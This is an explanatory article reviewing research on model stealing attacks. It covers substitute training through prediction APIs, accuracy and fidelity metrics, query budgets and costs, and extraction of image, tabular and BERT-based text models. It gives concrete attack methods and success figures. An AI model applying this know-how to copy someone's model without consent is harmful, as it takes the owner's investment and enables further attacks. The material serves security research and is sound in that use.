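# Extending the Model Stealing Threat Model from Image Classifiers to Language, Tabular and Other Models

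## The threat model built for image classifiers

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine learning model's behaviour, or recovering properties such as its internal weights, without the owner's consent. Usually, the owner keeps the trained model on private servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), so customers can send in a photograph or a loan application and receive the model's prediction. An attacker needs only a customer's access. They can send many inputs, record the predictions and use both to train a new model that behaves like the owner's. Researchers call the owner's model the target model and the copy the substitute model. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) also found the copy called a "surrogate", "knockoff", "clone" or "student".

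Model owners have reason to worry about copying, because a good model takes labelled data, computing time and expert tuning to build, and an attacker can copy it for little more than the price of the queries. The attacker can then stop paying for predictions or open a cheaper rival service. Having a copy on their own machine also makes other attacks easier, since they can search at leisure for an email that a spam filter would let through, or probe the copy for traces of private records from the training data.

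A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Without one, an attack's success rate is hard to interpret, because copying a model is easier with the owner's training data than with random pictures. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) presented the most detailed threat model for model stealing so far. They based it on attacks on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and argued that most of it holds in other domains. The obvious places to check that argument are language models, which return text, and tabular models, which take rows of named columns such as age and income.

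### Copying a model by querying it

The attack behind this threat model is substitute training. Suppose a target model $f$ names the species of bird in a photograph. The attacker first chooses a set of unlabelled pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$, which may be photographs of birds, photographs of anything else, or the output of an image generator. The attacker then queries the target by sending it each picture through the API, and stores the results as a dataset of pairs $(x_i, f(x_i))$, labelled by the target instead of by paid annotators. Finally, the attacker picks an architecture (the layout of a neural network's layers) and adjusts the weights of the substitute $\hat f$ until its outputs on the collected pictures are close to the target's.

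A loss function measures how close. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, the best-known attack of this kind on images, used the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities:

$$L(y, \hat y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log \hat y_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $y_k$ and $\hat y_k$ are the probabilities that the target and the substitute give to class $k$. For a given answer from the target, the loss is smallest when the two lists of probabilities agree. If the target gives a picture 0.7 for grebe and 0.2 for finch, the substitute learns that the bird also looks a little like a finch, which it could not learn from the label "grebe" alone.

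The attacker can also repeat these steps in a loop, using each round of answers to choose the next inputs. Orekondy and colleagues tried both ways. Their random strategy ignores the answers when choosing images, so it may waste queries on photographs of dogs when the target classifies only birds. Their adaptive strategy favours kinds of image that have produced a high reward so far, for example because the target classified them with high confidence or the substitute still misclassified them. The procedure was still in use in 2026, when *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* used Knockoff Nets and plain querying of a prediction API as its two black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

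Substitute training closely resembles distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. Companies use distillation legitimately to shrink their own large models, and someone who distils their own model usually has its internals, its original training data and the true labels. A thief works without permission and has only the model's outputs. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore count a distillation method as usable for theft only if it needs nothing except the larger model's outputs and starts after that model has finished training. They also exclude side-channel attacks, in which the attacker infers a model's properties from power consumption, electromagnetic emissions, timing or cache behaviour. Those attacks need a different kind of access and usually aim to recover exact weights or architecture, so their results are hard to compare with query counts.

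### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Three measures tell an attacker, or a researcher playing one, how good the copy is. In the formulas below, $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not, and $N$ is the number of test inputs. Accuracy is how often the substitute gives the correct answer $y_i$:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big)$$

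Fidelity is how often the substitute gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose the target classifies 90 of 100 test pictures correctly. The substitute agrees with it on 85 of those 90, repeats 4 of its 10 mistakes, and gets 2 of the other 6 right. Its accuracy is 87% and its fidelity 89%. If the substitute had corrected all ten mistakes, its accuracy would have risen to 95% and its fidelity would have fallen to 85%. A thief who wants a good bird classifier would prefer that outcome, but one who wants to study the target's weaknesses would not, because the substitute would repeat none of the target's mistakes.

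Transferability concerns those weaknesses. An adversarial example is an input $x_i' = x_i + \varepsilon$ with a small alteration $\varepsilon$ that changes a model's prediction. The attacker makes such examples against the substitute, so that $\hat f(x_i') \neq \hat f(x_i)$, and transferability is the share of them that also fool the target:

$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big)$$

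The August 2025 preprint by Oliynyk and colleagues prints the last condition as $f(x_i') \neq f(x_i')$, which can never hold because it compares the target's answer with itself. The intended condition is $f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)$, since they write that the altered input should also push the target into a wrong class. A more serious problem with transferability as a measure is that the score depends on how the attacker makes the examples. In the 12 papers whose settings they compared, the largest permitted alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger alterations fool more models regardless of the quality of the theft, and Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that scores from different papers cannot be used for a ranking.

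### From prediction services to image networks

The first query attacks on commercial models mostly targeted models trained on tabular data. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts to stand in for a victim's models, and attacked them through the services' prediction interfaces. Three of the four targets were tabular. Copying a logistic regression trained on the Adult dataset of personal records took 1,485 queries, a decision tree trained on German Credit took 1,150, and a decision tree trained on a survey about steak took 4,013. Every copy matched its target on all the inputs tested.

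These attacks mostly solved for the target instead of imitating it. A logistic regression with $d$ input features has a weight vector $w$ and a constant $\beta$, and it returns the probability

$$f_1(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Inverting $\sigma$ turns each answer into a linear equation, $w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{1 - f_1(x)}$. There are $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ linearly independent queries determine the model completely, however much training data the owner used. Across the two-class datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tested, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Equation solving does not work on decision trees, because a tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf with a fixed answer. For trees, the attackers used the confidence value returned with each answer to identify the leaf. They changed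 one feature at a time and noted where the value changed, which revealed the tests along the path. For APIs that returned only labels, they extended an algorithm by Lowd and Meek, who had studied linear spam filters in the mid-2000s. This required up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

Tramèr and colleagues also defined a threat model, which differs in parts from the later version for images. Their attacker might know the training algorithm, its settings, and how raw records were turned into numerical features, or might know none of these. The attacker's knowledge of the training data was limited to what the API disclosed. They used two measures of how closely the stolen model matched the original, disagreement on test data and disagreement on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. They called one minus the disagreement "extraction accuracy", which is now called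 fidelity. The uniform measure suits tables whose columns have known ranges, but an image with uniformly drawn pixels is almost always noise.

The conference version of *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) reported that the method of Tramèr and colleagues did no better than chance on the paper's target models. A large image network has millions of weights, which an attacker cannot recover by solving a small system of equations. The attacker instead trains a substitute network to imitate the target, and the choice of query images starts to matter. Random vectors are enough to determine a logistic regression, but a substitute network learns only about the regions of input space that its queries reach. This helps to explain why the attacker's data come first in a threat model for image classifiers.

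The division of that threat model into knowledge, capabilities and goals comes from *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, which extended earlier taxonomies. The review represents the attacker's knowledge as $\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. A hat over an item marks limited knowledge of it. For instance, an attacker with $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ has gathered surrogate data from a similar source, and one with $\hat f$ uses a surrogate learner because the real algorithm is unknown. These surrogates are forerunners of the later categories for data and architecture. The review covers model stealing only briefly, as an attack on confidentiality by someone who controls the inputs at test time.

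Oliynyk and colleagues kept the three headings but changed some of their contents. For Biggio and Roli, capability meant whether the attacker can tamper with training examples or only with test inputs, and within what limits. In the 2025 version, it means the number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues also dropped the feature set. This doesn't matter for images, since anyone attacking an image network knows that the features are the pixels, as Biggio and Roli observed, but it does for tables, where the owner may have merged, scaled or recoded the columns before training.

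### Knowledge, capabilities and goals

For their 2025 threat model, Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour. Image classifiers are by far the most common target, with 47 papers; the rest deal with text classifiers, language models, graphs, recommender systems, object detectors and others. Only a few of the 47 state a threat model, and some of those never test it, so Oliynyk and colleagues inferred most entries in their classification from the experiments. The classification is in effect a record of what researchers did in the laboratory, and a real attacker may know more or less than the attacker in those experiments.

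What the attacker knows about the target's training data has four levels:

- Original data come from the same distribution as the training data.
- Problem-domain data share the subject but come from a different distribution, such as bird photographs from another collection.
- Non-problem-domain data are real data unrelated to the task.
- In a data-free attack, the attacker trains the substitute on no real data at all, usually on synthetic images.

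When experimenters train the target on half of a dataset and give the attacker the other half, the attacker has none of the target's training images. Oliynyk and colleagues still class the attacker's data as original because its distribution is so close to that of the training data. Supposedly unrelated collections often contain some relevant images by accident, but they class these as non-problem-domain data because more than half of the samples were unrelated in every such paper. The data-free level is the loosest. It includes attackers who train an image generator on real photographs, or download one trained that way, as long as they query the target with synthetic images only. The label therefore describes the substitute's training set and gives little indication of what other data the attacker had. Other taxonomies are coarser. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), for example,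 divides the theft of behaviour only into data-based and data-free extraction.

In this threat model, an attacker can have one of three levels of knowledge about the target's outputs. At the first level, the target returns only a label, the name of the predicted class. At the second, it returns a probability for every class or the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. At the third, it adds an explanation, typically a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction. Such maps come from gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes inside the model. This ordering from least to most information assumes that each answer is one choice from a fixed list of classes.

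Architecture has only two values, same or different. The reasoning is that an attacker who knows the target's architecture can reuse it, and one who does not must pick another. The authors take the value from the experiments, so they record whether the two architectures matched. A match can also be a coincidence, as the profile below shows.

Pre-trained models are the fourth kind of knowledge, and Oliynyk and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked it. Most attackers, when they can, download a network already trained on a large public collection, commonly ImageNet, and continue training it on the target's answers instead of starting from random weights. If that collection resembles the target's training data, the attacker begins with an advantage that the other categories do not capture. A downloaded image generator gives a similar head start to a data-free attack. However, Oliynyk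 and colleagues could not include pre-training in their classification because too few papers report it. Of the 47 papers, 29 do not report how the substitute's training began, nine report training it from scratch, seven report starting from pre-trained weights, and two report trying both. Only seven report how the target model's training began. The classification used to decide which attacks are comparable therefore has 24 combinations of data, outputs and architecture, and excludes pre-training.

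The query budget is the only attacker capability in the threat model. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish this budget, an external limit on the queries an attacker can make, from the number of queries an attack needs to work. The limit may come from the API's rules, the attacker's funds, or a monitoring system that cuts off suspicious customers. Their classification has four bands: below 10,000 queries, up to 100,000, up to a million, and above a million. They assign each paper to a band by the largest number of queries used in its experiments, which does not exactly match either the budget or the number needed. Attacks that use real images often stop when the dataset runs out, so their query counts don't show how many queries a commercial service would allow.

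The attacker's goals correspond to the three measures. An attacker who wants a working classifier aims for accuracy, one who wants the target's exact behaviour, including its errors, aims for fidelity, and one who plans to fool the target later aims for transferability. The paper also discusses an older taxonomy by Jagielski and colleagues, which adds a stricter goal, functional equivalence, in which the copy gives the target's answer on every possible input. None of the three measures appears in all 47 papers. Recovering an architecture or weights is model stealing in the broad sense, but this part of the threat model deliberately excludes it.

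### Knockoff Nets in profile

Orekondy and colleagues attacked four models, one of which distinguished 200 species of bird. It was a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, which they had started from ImageNet weights and trained further on about 6,000 photographs.

The attacker queried the bird classifier with images from ILSVRC, a 1.2-million-image part of ImageNet with 1,000 everyday categories. Only 1% of the target's bird classes also appeared among those categories, so this is a clear case of non-problem-domain data. The same level also covers a target that recognised 256 kinds of general object, where the overlap was 42%, and one that graded eye disease, where it was zero.

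In the Knockoff Nets attack, the target returned a full list of probabilities, which later experiments shortened. The attacker knew neither the target's architecture nor what its output classes stood for. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) re-examined the attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* and called the adversary weaker than those in earlier work because it lacked this knowledge. They noted, however, that it still relied on complete probability lists and a public pre-trained network. Oliynyk and colleagues nevertheless classify Knockoff Nets under both "same" and "different" architecture. The experimenters tried several networks as substitutes, including a ResNet-34.

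The substitute also began from ImageNet weights, so ImageNet was used to pretrain both models and to query the target. The category "non-problem-domain data" reflects the difference between everyday pictures and pictures of birds, but it doesn't account for the models' shared pretraining.

The formal statement of the attack includes the query budget as a variable, $B$, and each query has a cost. Orekondy and colleagues made a reasonable copy of a real image-analysis service's model for about 30 dollars. They mainly wanted the copy to be accurate on the target's own test images, and secondarily to use few queries.

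*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) later used a different threat model to attack networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In one setting, the attacker had problem-domain data from a similar collection called CINIC-10. The target returned only labels, the query budget was fixed in advance at five sizes from 1,000 to 45,000, and the experiment measured both accuracy and fidelity. This attacker has better data than the one in Knockoff Nets but receives less informative answers, so comparing the two success rates would not show which method is better.

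### The authors' view of other domains

Oliynyk and colleagues claim in their abstract that their findings and recommendations transfer to other problem domains. They support this with a discussion near the end of the paper that goes through the threat model's components one at a time. They ran no experiments to test the claim, and all their statistics come from image classifiers. Earlier in the paper, they call work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate attacks. The two statements are compatible if the claim is only that the components carry over, which is roughly what the discussion argues. That carryover is unsurprising, since every query attack has inputs, outputs, a budget and a purpose. It is harder to establish whether the levels within each component still separate strong attackers from weak ones.

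The paper acknowledges some of this. It says the output levels will probably need to be extended, merged or adapted, and gives segmentation as an example, because a model that labels every pixel reveals more in each answer than a classifier does. In trajectory prediction, where a model forecasts a vehicle's path, success is measured in metres of deviation instead of correct labels. The paper is less clear about pre-trained models. Its discussion says that this item transfers in a straightforward way, but its description of the item notes that the supply of public pre-trained models differs from one kind of data to another.

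| Component | Authors' view | What they expect to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Carries over, with adaptation | Levels still follow similarity to the original data; some data types restrict which inputs are possible |
| Outputs | Needs adapting | The three levels may need extending, merging or redefining |
| Architecture | Carries over directly | Nothing |
| Pre-trained models | Carries over directly | Nothing in the concept; availability varies by domain |
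| Query budget | Carries over directly | Only the scale of the numbers |
| Goals | Needs adapting | The three aims remain; each task needs its own measure of success |

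## What each kind of knowledge is worth against image classifiers

*Attackers Can Do Better* provides the most systematic measurements of how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker against image classifiers. In it, Oliynyk and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied the attacker. They trained three target models on CIFAR-10. SimpleNet, a small network with about 5 million weights, classified 91.76% of the test images correctly. The other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million weights each. One was trained from scratch and reached 93.61%, and the other started from ImageNet weights and reached 97.14%.

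They trained 180 substitutes against each target, one for each combination of three architectures, three sources of query images, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing the queries. The targets returned only labels. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 substitutes always started from ImageNet weights, while SimpleNet substitutes always started from scratch, so any difference between SimpleNet and the ResNets could come from architecture, pre-training or both.

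### Query images

The source of the query images mattered a lot. The table gives the fidelity of a ResNet-18 substitute to the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, when queries were chosen at random.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 (original data) | CINIC-10 (problem-domain data) | Generated images (data-free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% | 82.24% | 69.52% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
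| 20,000 | 92.40% | 87.52% | 76.19% |
| 45,000 | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

A thousand CIFAR-10 images produced a better copy than 45,000 generated images, and about as good a copy as 5,000 CINIC-10 images. With more queries, the gap between CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 narrowed from 11 percentage points to under 4. The generated images stayed at least 16 points behind CIFAR-10 at every query budget.

The attacker's original data in this experiment must have been the same training set that the targets learned from. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, and Oliynyk and colleagues kept the test pictures for the final evaluation. That leaves only the training pictures to supply the attacker's 50,000 (45,000 for queries and 5,000 for validation).

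They attribute CINIC-10's advantage over the generated images to its greater complexity, which they infer from the attacker's validation scores. With 45,000 queries, the substitute trained on CINIC-10 agreed with the target on 77.88% of held-back CINIC-10 pictures and 89.64% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The substitute trained on generated images agreed on 92.94% of held-back generated pictures but only 77.28% of the test pictures, so an attacker who checks a copy on generated pictures will overestimate how well it matches the target. Complexity may not be the only cause, since CINIC-10 also consists of real photographs.

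The threat model of Oliynyk and colleagues counts the attack with generated images as data-free, but the attacker still knew a good deal. The images came from Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, prompted with the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The experimenters also refined the prompts by hand. For example, "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they listed 31 kinds, from cassowaries to nuthatches.

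Class names do not always work this well. In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried prompting the same kind of generator with "a photo of a" and the class name. With 500 images per class, the substitute reached 27.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where Oliynyk and colleagues had reached 69.44% with the same number of queries. Much of the difference probably comes from pre-training, since the SimpleNet substitute, which had none, reached only 37.5% on the generated images. On satellite pictures sorted by land use, the substitute reached 51.2% and the target 98.2%, because the generator did not draw the scenes from above. Against a public filter for sexual images, the method did no better than chance, because the generator failed to produce images of the "not safe" class. Stealix's own method, which starts from one real picture per class and rewrites its prompts according to the target's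 outputs, reached 65.9% on the satellite task.

Data-free attackers can do better than some attackers who use real photographs. With 10,000 label-only queries, the best data-free result of Oliynyk and colleagues was 78.55% fidelity. They list two earlier attacks that reached 64.23% and 75.40% using unrelated photographs and the same number of queries. The comparison is rough because the targets differed. It still suggests that the four data levels do not strictly rank attackers from strongest to weakest, because a generator prompted with the right class names can supply more relevant pictures than a collection on another subject.

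### Architecture and pre-training

Knowing the target's architecture brought almost no advantage. When the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a smaller ResNet-18 substitute reached 82.50% fidelity with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, while a ResNet-34 substitute reached 78.74%. With 45,000 queries, the two were practically equal. When the target was SimpleNet, a SimpleNet substitute reached 90.61% and a ResNet-34 substitute reached 91.95%.

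Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose a substitute architecture that suits the query data rather than the target model. Their full results moderately support this. Across three targets and five query budgets, ResNet-18 had higher fidelity than ResNet-34 in 8 of 15 comparisons on CIFAR-10, but in only 4 of 15 on CINIC-10, the harder dataset. Some of these differences are well under one point.

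Pre-training seems to matter far more, especially when queries are few. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the SimpleNet substitute reached 51.01% fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, about 31 points below the pre-trained ResNet-18. With 45,000 pictures, the gap was 2 points. Architecture accounts for some unknown part of the gap, but SimpleNet can reach over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain its low fidelity at 1,000 pictures.

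The target's pre-training also affects fidelity. SimpleNet trained on 45,000 generated images reached 68.34% fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, but 51.01% to the pre-trained one. With CIFAR-10 images, the difference was about one point. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to train the substitute the way the owner trained the target, if they can find out how.

Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, studied the case where the owner and the attacker use the same public network. They sent 5,000 ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10 targets that returned labels, and used a large Vision Transformer, a more recent kind of image network, as the substitute. It agreed with a target built on the same transformer 94.28% of the time, but with one built on ResNet-18 only 73.20% of the time. Owner and attacker had both left the public network unchanged and trained only a final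 layer on top, so when they used the same network, the attacker could download nearly all of the target and had only that layer to imitate.

### Query selection and richer answers

Active learning, the best of the selection methods that Oliynyk and colleagues tried, works in rounds:

1. The attacker trains a substitute on the answers to a small random set of queries.
2. An algorithm called DeepFool finds the unqueried pictures that need the smallest alteration to change the substitute's prediction. These lie near the boundary between two classes.
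3. From these candidates the attacker picks a set that is well spread out, queries the target with it, and retrains the substitute on all the answers so far.

With generated images and 10,000 queries, this method raised fidelity by 3 to 5 points, depending on the target. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries it sometimes lowered fidelity, possibly because the first substitute was too poor to rank the images. A second method, which queries the target with images already altered by DeepFool, gave smaller and less consistent gains. With real images and up to 20,000 queries, optimising the queries added about 0.5 to 1.7 points for the ResNet-18 substitute and the target trained from scratch. Replacing CINIC-10 with CIFAR-10 at the same budgets added between 5 and 11 points.

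Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, reached the same ranking with a different method. They gave the attacker a random share of the target's real training data and measured how much querying with other images helped. Their CIFAR-10 target had 95.54% accuracy and returned probabilities. With 10% of the training data and no other queries, the substitute reached 79.21%, and with half of the data it reached 92.09%. They then added other images, such as house numbers or random pixels, until the attacker had as many queries as the training set has images. An attacker with 1% of the original data improved by up to 50%, but one with half of it improved by at most 1.4%.

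They also compared three sources of labels for the same original pictures: the target's probabilities, the target's labels alone, and the true labels. The three substitutes were almost equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. Shafran and colleagues call such a target a labelling oracle, because it gives the attacker only what a human annotator would have provided. Probabilities helped mainly when the attacker had little relevant data. With 1% of the original data and random-pixel images, using probabilities raised accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10% of the original data, the gain shrank to 1.25 percentage points.

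### Why mistakes are hard to copy

In the strongest attack on the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, Oliynyk and colleagues used a pre-trained ResNet-34 and 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries. The substitute reached 96.67% accuracy, three points more than its target, but only 93.50% fidelity. Counts derived from their figures show that the target classified 9,361 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. The substitute also got 9,215 of those right and got the other 146 wrong. Of the target's 639 mistakes, the substitute repeated 135, corrected 452, and gave a different wrong answer on 52.

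The table gives the same breakdown for all three targets, each attacked by a substitute of its own architecture with 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries.

| Target | Target accuracy | Correct answers copied | Mistakes copied | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% | 90.61% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% | 93.50% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% | 96.84% |

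One likely reason for the low share of copied mistakes is that the attacker saw very few of them. The attacker sent the target's own training pictures, which a network usually labels almost perfectly. The answers were then close to the true labels, so the substitute learned the task instead of the target's peculiarities. The substitute's 96.67% is close to the 97.14% that the same pre-trained architecture reached when the owner trained it on true labels.

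CINIC-10 queries should expose more mistakes. With these queries, the same kind of substitute copied 42% of the mistakes made by the target trained from scratch, twice the earlier share. But this substitute was less accurate, at 90.15%, and some of its additional errors may have matched the target's by coincidence. Against the pre-trained target, the share of copied mistakes fell from 51% to 42%.

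Mistakes were easier to copy when both models had been trained from scratch or both had started from ImageNet weights. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect the shared training strategy is responsible. Similarly trained networks may simply fail on the same pictures, whether or not one has queried the other.

### Whether target accuracy limits fidelity

Since substitutes copy correct answers better than mistakes, Oliynyk and colleagues describe the target's accuracy as a bottleneck for fidelity. If $a$ is the target's accuracy, $c$ the share of its correct answers that the substitute copies, and $m$ the share of its mistakes that the substitute copies, then

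$$\text{Fidelity} = a\,c + (1-a)\,m$$

By this formula, fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy $a$ whenever the substitute copies more mistakes than it loses correct answers. A ResNet-34 substitute trained with 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries to SimpleNet lost 141 correct answers and copied 160 mistakes, which gave 91.95% fidelity against a target accuracy of 91.76%. Oliynyk and colleagues also list an earlier attack by Pape and colleagues with a similarly small margin, 94.09% fidelity against a target accuracy of 93.70%.

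The weaker claim, that more accurate targets are easier to copy faithfully, holds for the pre-trained substitutes with 45,000 queries from CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10. The order reverses with generated images. A ResNet-18 substitute reached 78.78% fidelity against SimpleNet, the least accurate target, and 74.00% against the most accurate one. Raj and Varma found another exception on Caltech-256, which covers 256 kinds of object. When they fully retrained the public networks for the task, agreement was 62.25% for a target with 93.44% accuracy and 56.98% for one with 95.14%.

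Fidelity often lands near the target's accuracy, and research on ordinary training offers an explanation. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that pairs of networks with the same architecture, trained separately on CIFAR-10, disagreed about as often as each was wrong. Two networks with 7% error would then agree on about 93% of test pictures, although neither had queried the other. A fidelity score close to the target's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the substitute has learned anything particular to its target. A fairer test would compare the substitute's fidelity with that of a network trained on the true labels.

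### Whether stealing is cheaper than training

Shafran and colleagues count an attack aimed at accuracy as a success if the copy performs as well as the target and costs less than building it honestly. They write the owner's cost as $n(p + d)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $p$ the price of a label and $d$ the cost of collecting an example. The attacker's cost has the same form, $n'(p' + d')$, with $p'$ the price of a query. The attack pays only if

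$$n'(p' + d') < n(p + d)$$

Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost about $2,000 at Google's price or $2,400 at Amazon's, and collecting them is practically free. A well-known data-free attack needs 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than labelling at Amazon's price only if a query costs less than $0.00012. For an attacker who already has 3,000 original pictures, the limit is $0.80 per query, but someone with that many relevant pictures could pay annotators to label them instead. Shafran and colleagues conclude that attackers often face costs similar to the owner's and that the literature exaggerates the practical threat.

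The data-free attack by Oliynyk and colleagues is a partial answer. It reached 78.51% accuracy with 10,000 queries, almost the same as an earlier label-only attack that used 20 million. They say commercial image services usually charge about $0.001 per query, so the queries would cost about $10. But 78.51% is far below the target's 93.61%, so the attack doesn't meet the requirement that the copy perform as well as the original. In place of more queries, it also uses the class names, a generator that can produce images of those classes, and a pre-trained substitute model. This agrees with Shafran and colleagues' view that an attacker needs either prior knowledge or a very large budget.

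The low price of queries is a stronger objection to the cost argument. At $0.001 each, the 45,000 CINIC-10 queries that gave a copy with 90.15% accuracy would cost $45, while Amazon's annotators would charge $1,800 for the same number of labels. At that price, querying the model saves money even if it only supplies labels. The comparison depends on the owner's pricing, and a specialised model may cost much more per query, but specialised labels also cost more. Shafran and colleagues give medical data as a case where no cheaper source of labels may exist. Their inequality also leaves out the cost of training and tuning, which the attacker may partly avoid.

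Shafran and colleagues also argue that attackers cannot succeed with both little data and few queries. To test this, they modified the target so that it answered normally when confident and otherwise returned consistent but false predictions. Unrelated queries then lost most of their value. But at a confidence threshold of 95%, the target also gave false predictions for 40.5% of genuine inputs, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 60.4%. At low thresholds the target stayed useful, but the attacker's performance barely changed. The experiment shows that the attacker relies on informative answers to unrelated queries, which an ordinary target gives.

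### Findings that may depend on images

The low value of unrelated queries is probably the finding most specific to images. When Shafran and colleagues repeated their tests on a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, random sequences of real words worked surprisingly well, while random letters, like random pixels, helped much less. They explain that random sequences of real words still share many common words with the training text, whereas random pixels share almost nothing with photographs.

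The data-free results depend on a public generator that can draw the target's classes from their names. This can fail even for image classifiers, as the satellite pictures show, and a table of loan applicants has no obvious equivalent of the prompt "a photo of a cat". The large benefit of pre-training likewise requires a public model trained on similar data. Using DeepFool to select queries requires inputs that an attacker can change by tiny amounts, which is possible with a pixel value but not with a word or a marital status.

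The link between target accuracy and fidelity may extend beyond neural networks. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) cites work by Nakkiran and Bansal, who found that disagreement nearly equals test error for decision trees and kernel methods as well as neural networks. But this finding concerns models that learn from examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead solved for the weights of a logistic regression, and their copy reproduced every answer regardless of the target's accuracy.

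## What the attacker knows about the training data, in text and in tables

The four-level data scale ranks an attacker's queries by how closely they resemble the target's training data. This ranking is easy to apply to a bird classifier, since photographs of birds are clearly closer than photographs of furniture. Text is harder to rank, because a text classifier can give useful answers to meaningless strings of words, and because developers of large language models rarely disclose their training data. With tabular data, the attacker may not even know which numbers are plausible inputs.

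### Random words and Wikipedia text

The best-known test of meaningless queries is *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019), which attacked models built on BERT, a public language model. BERT turns each word of a passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It learns to do this by filling in missing words in a large body of ordinary text. An owner who wants, say, a sentiment classifier adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. In these experiments, the attacker also downloaded BERT and fine-tuned it on the target's answers.

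There were four tasks:

- In SST2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- In MNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither.
- In SQuAD 1.1, it marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question.
- In BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

The attacker had no examples from any of these datasets. Krishna and colleagues made one set of queries from random words in Wikipedia's vocabulary and another from real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. These were not enough for tasks whose inputs have two related parts, so they added simple rules. For MNLI, they copied the first sentence and replaced three of its words to make the second. For SQuAD and BoolQ, they built a question from words in the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. One question made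 this way was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?"

The table gives the accuracy of the target and of the two substitutes. SQuAD is scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100. The attacker sent as many queries as the owner had training examples, except in the last row, where it sent 50 times as many. Costs are based on Google's prices for similar services.

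| Task | Queries | Cost | Target | Random words | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not reported | 72.7% |

Fidelity was usually a little higher than accuracy. On MNLI, for example, the substitute trained on Wikipedia text agreed with the target on 82.2% of the test inputs. When the attacker received only labels instead of probabilities, the substitute's accuracy fell by less than one point on each of the three classification tasks.

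More queries helped up to a point. On SQuAD, with a tenth of the queries in the table, random words gave 60.6 F1 and Wikipedia text gave 72.4. With ten times as many as in the table, the scores were 85.8 and 89.4, close to the target's 90.6. On MNLI, however, neither random words nor Wikipedia text gave accuracy above 80%, even with ten times the queries. BERT trained on a tenth of the real MNLI examples reached 81.9%, so about 39,000 original sentence pairs gave better results than 3.9 million made from Wikipedia. Original data worked best here, as they did for images.

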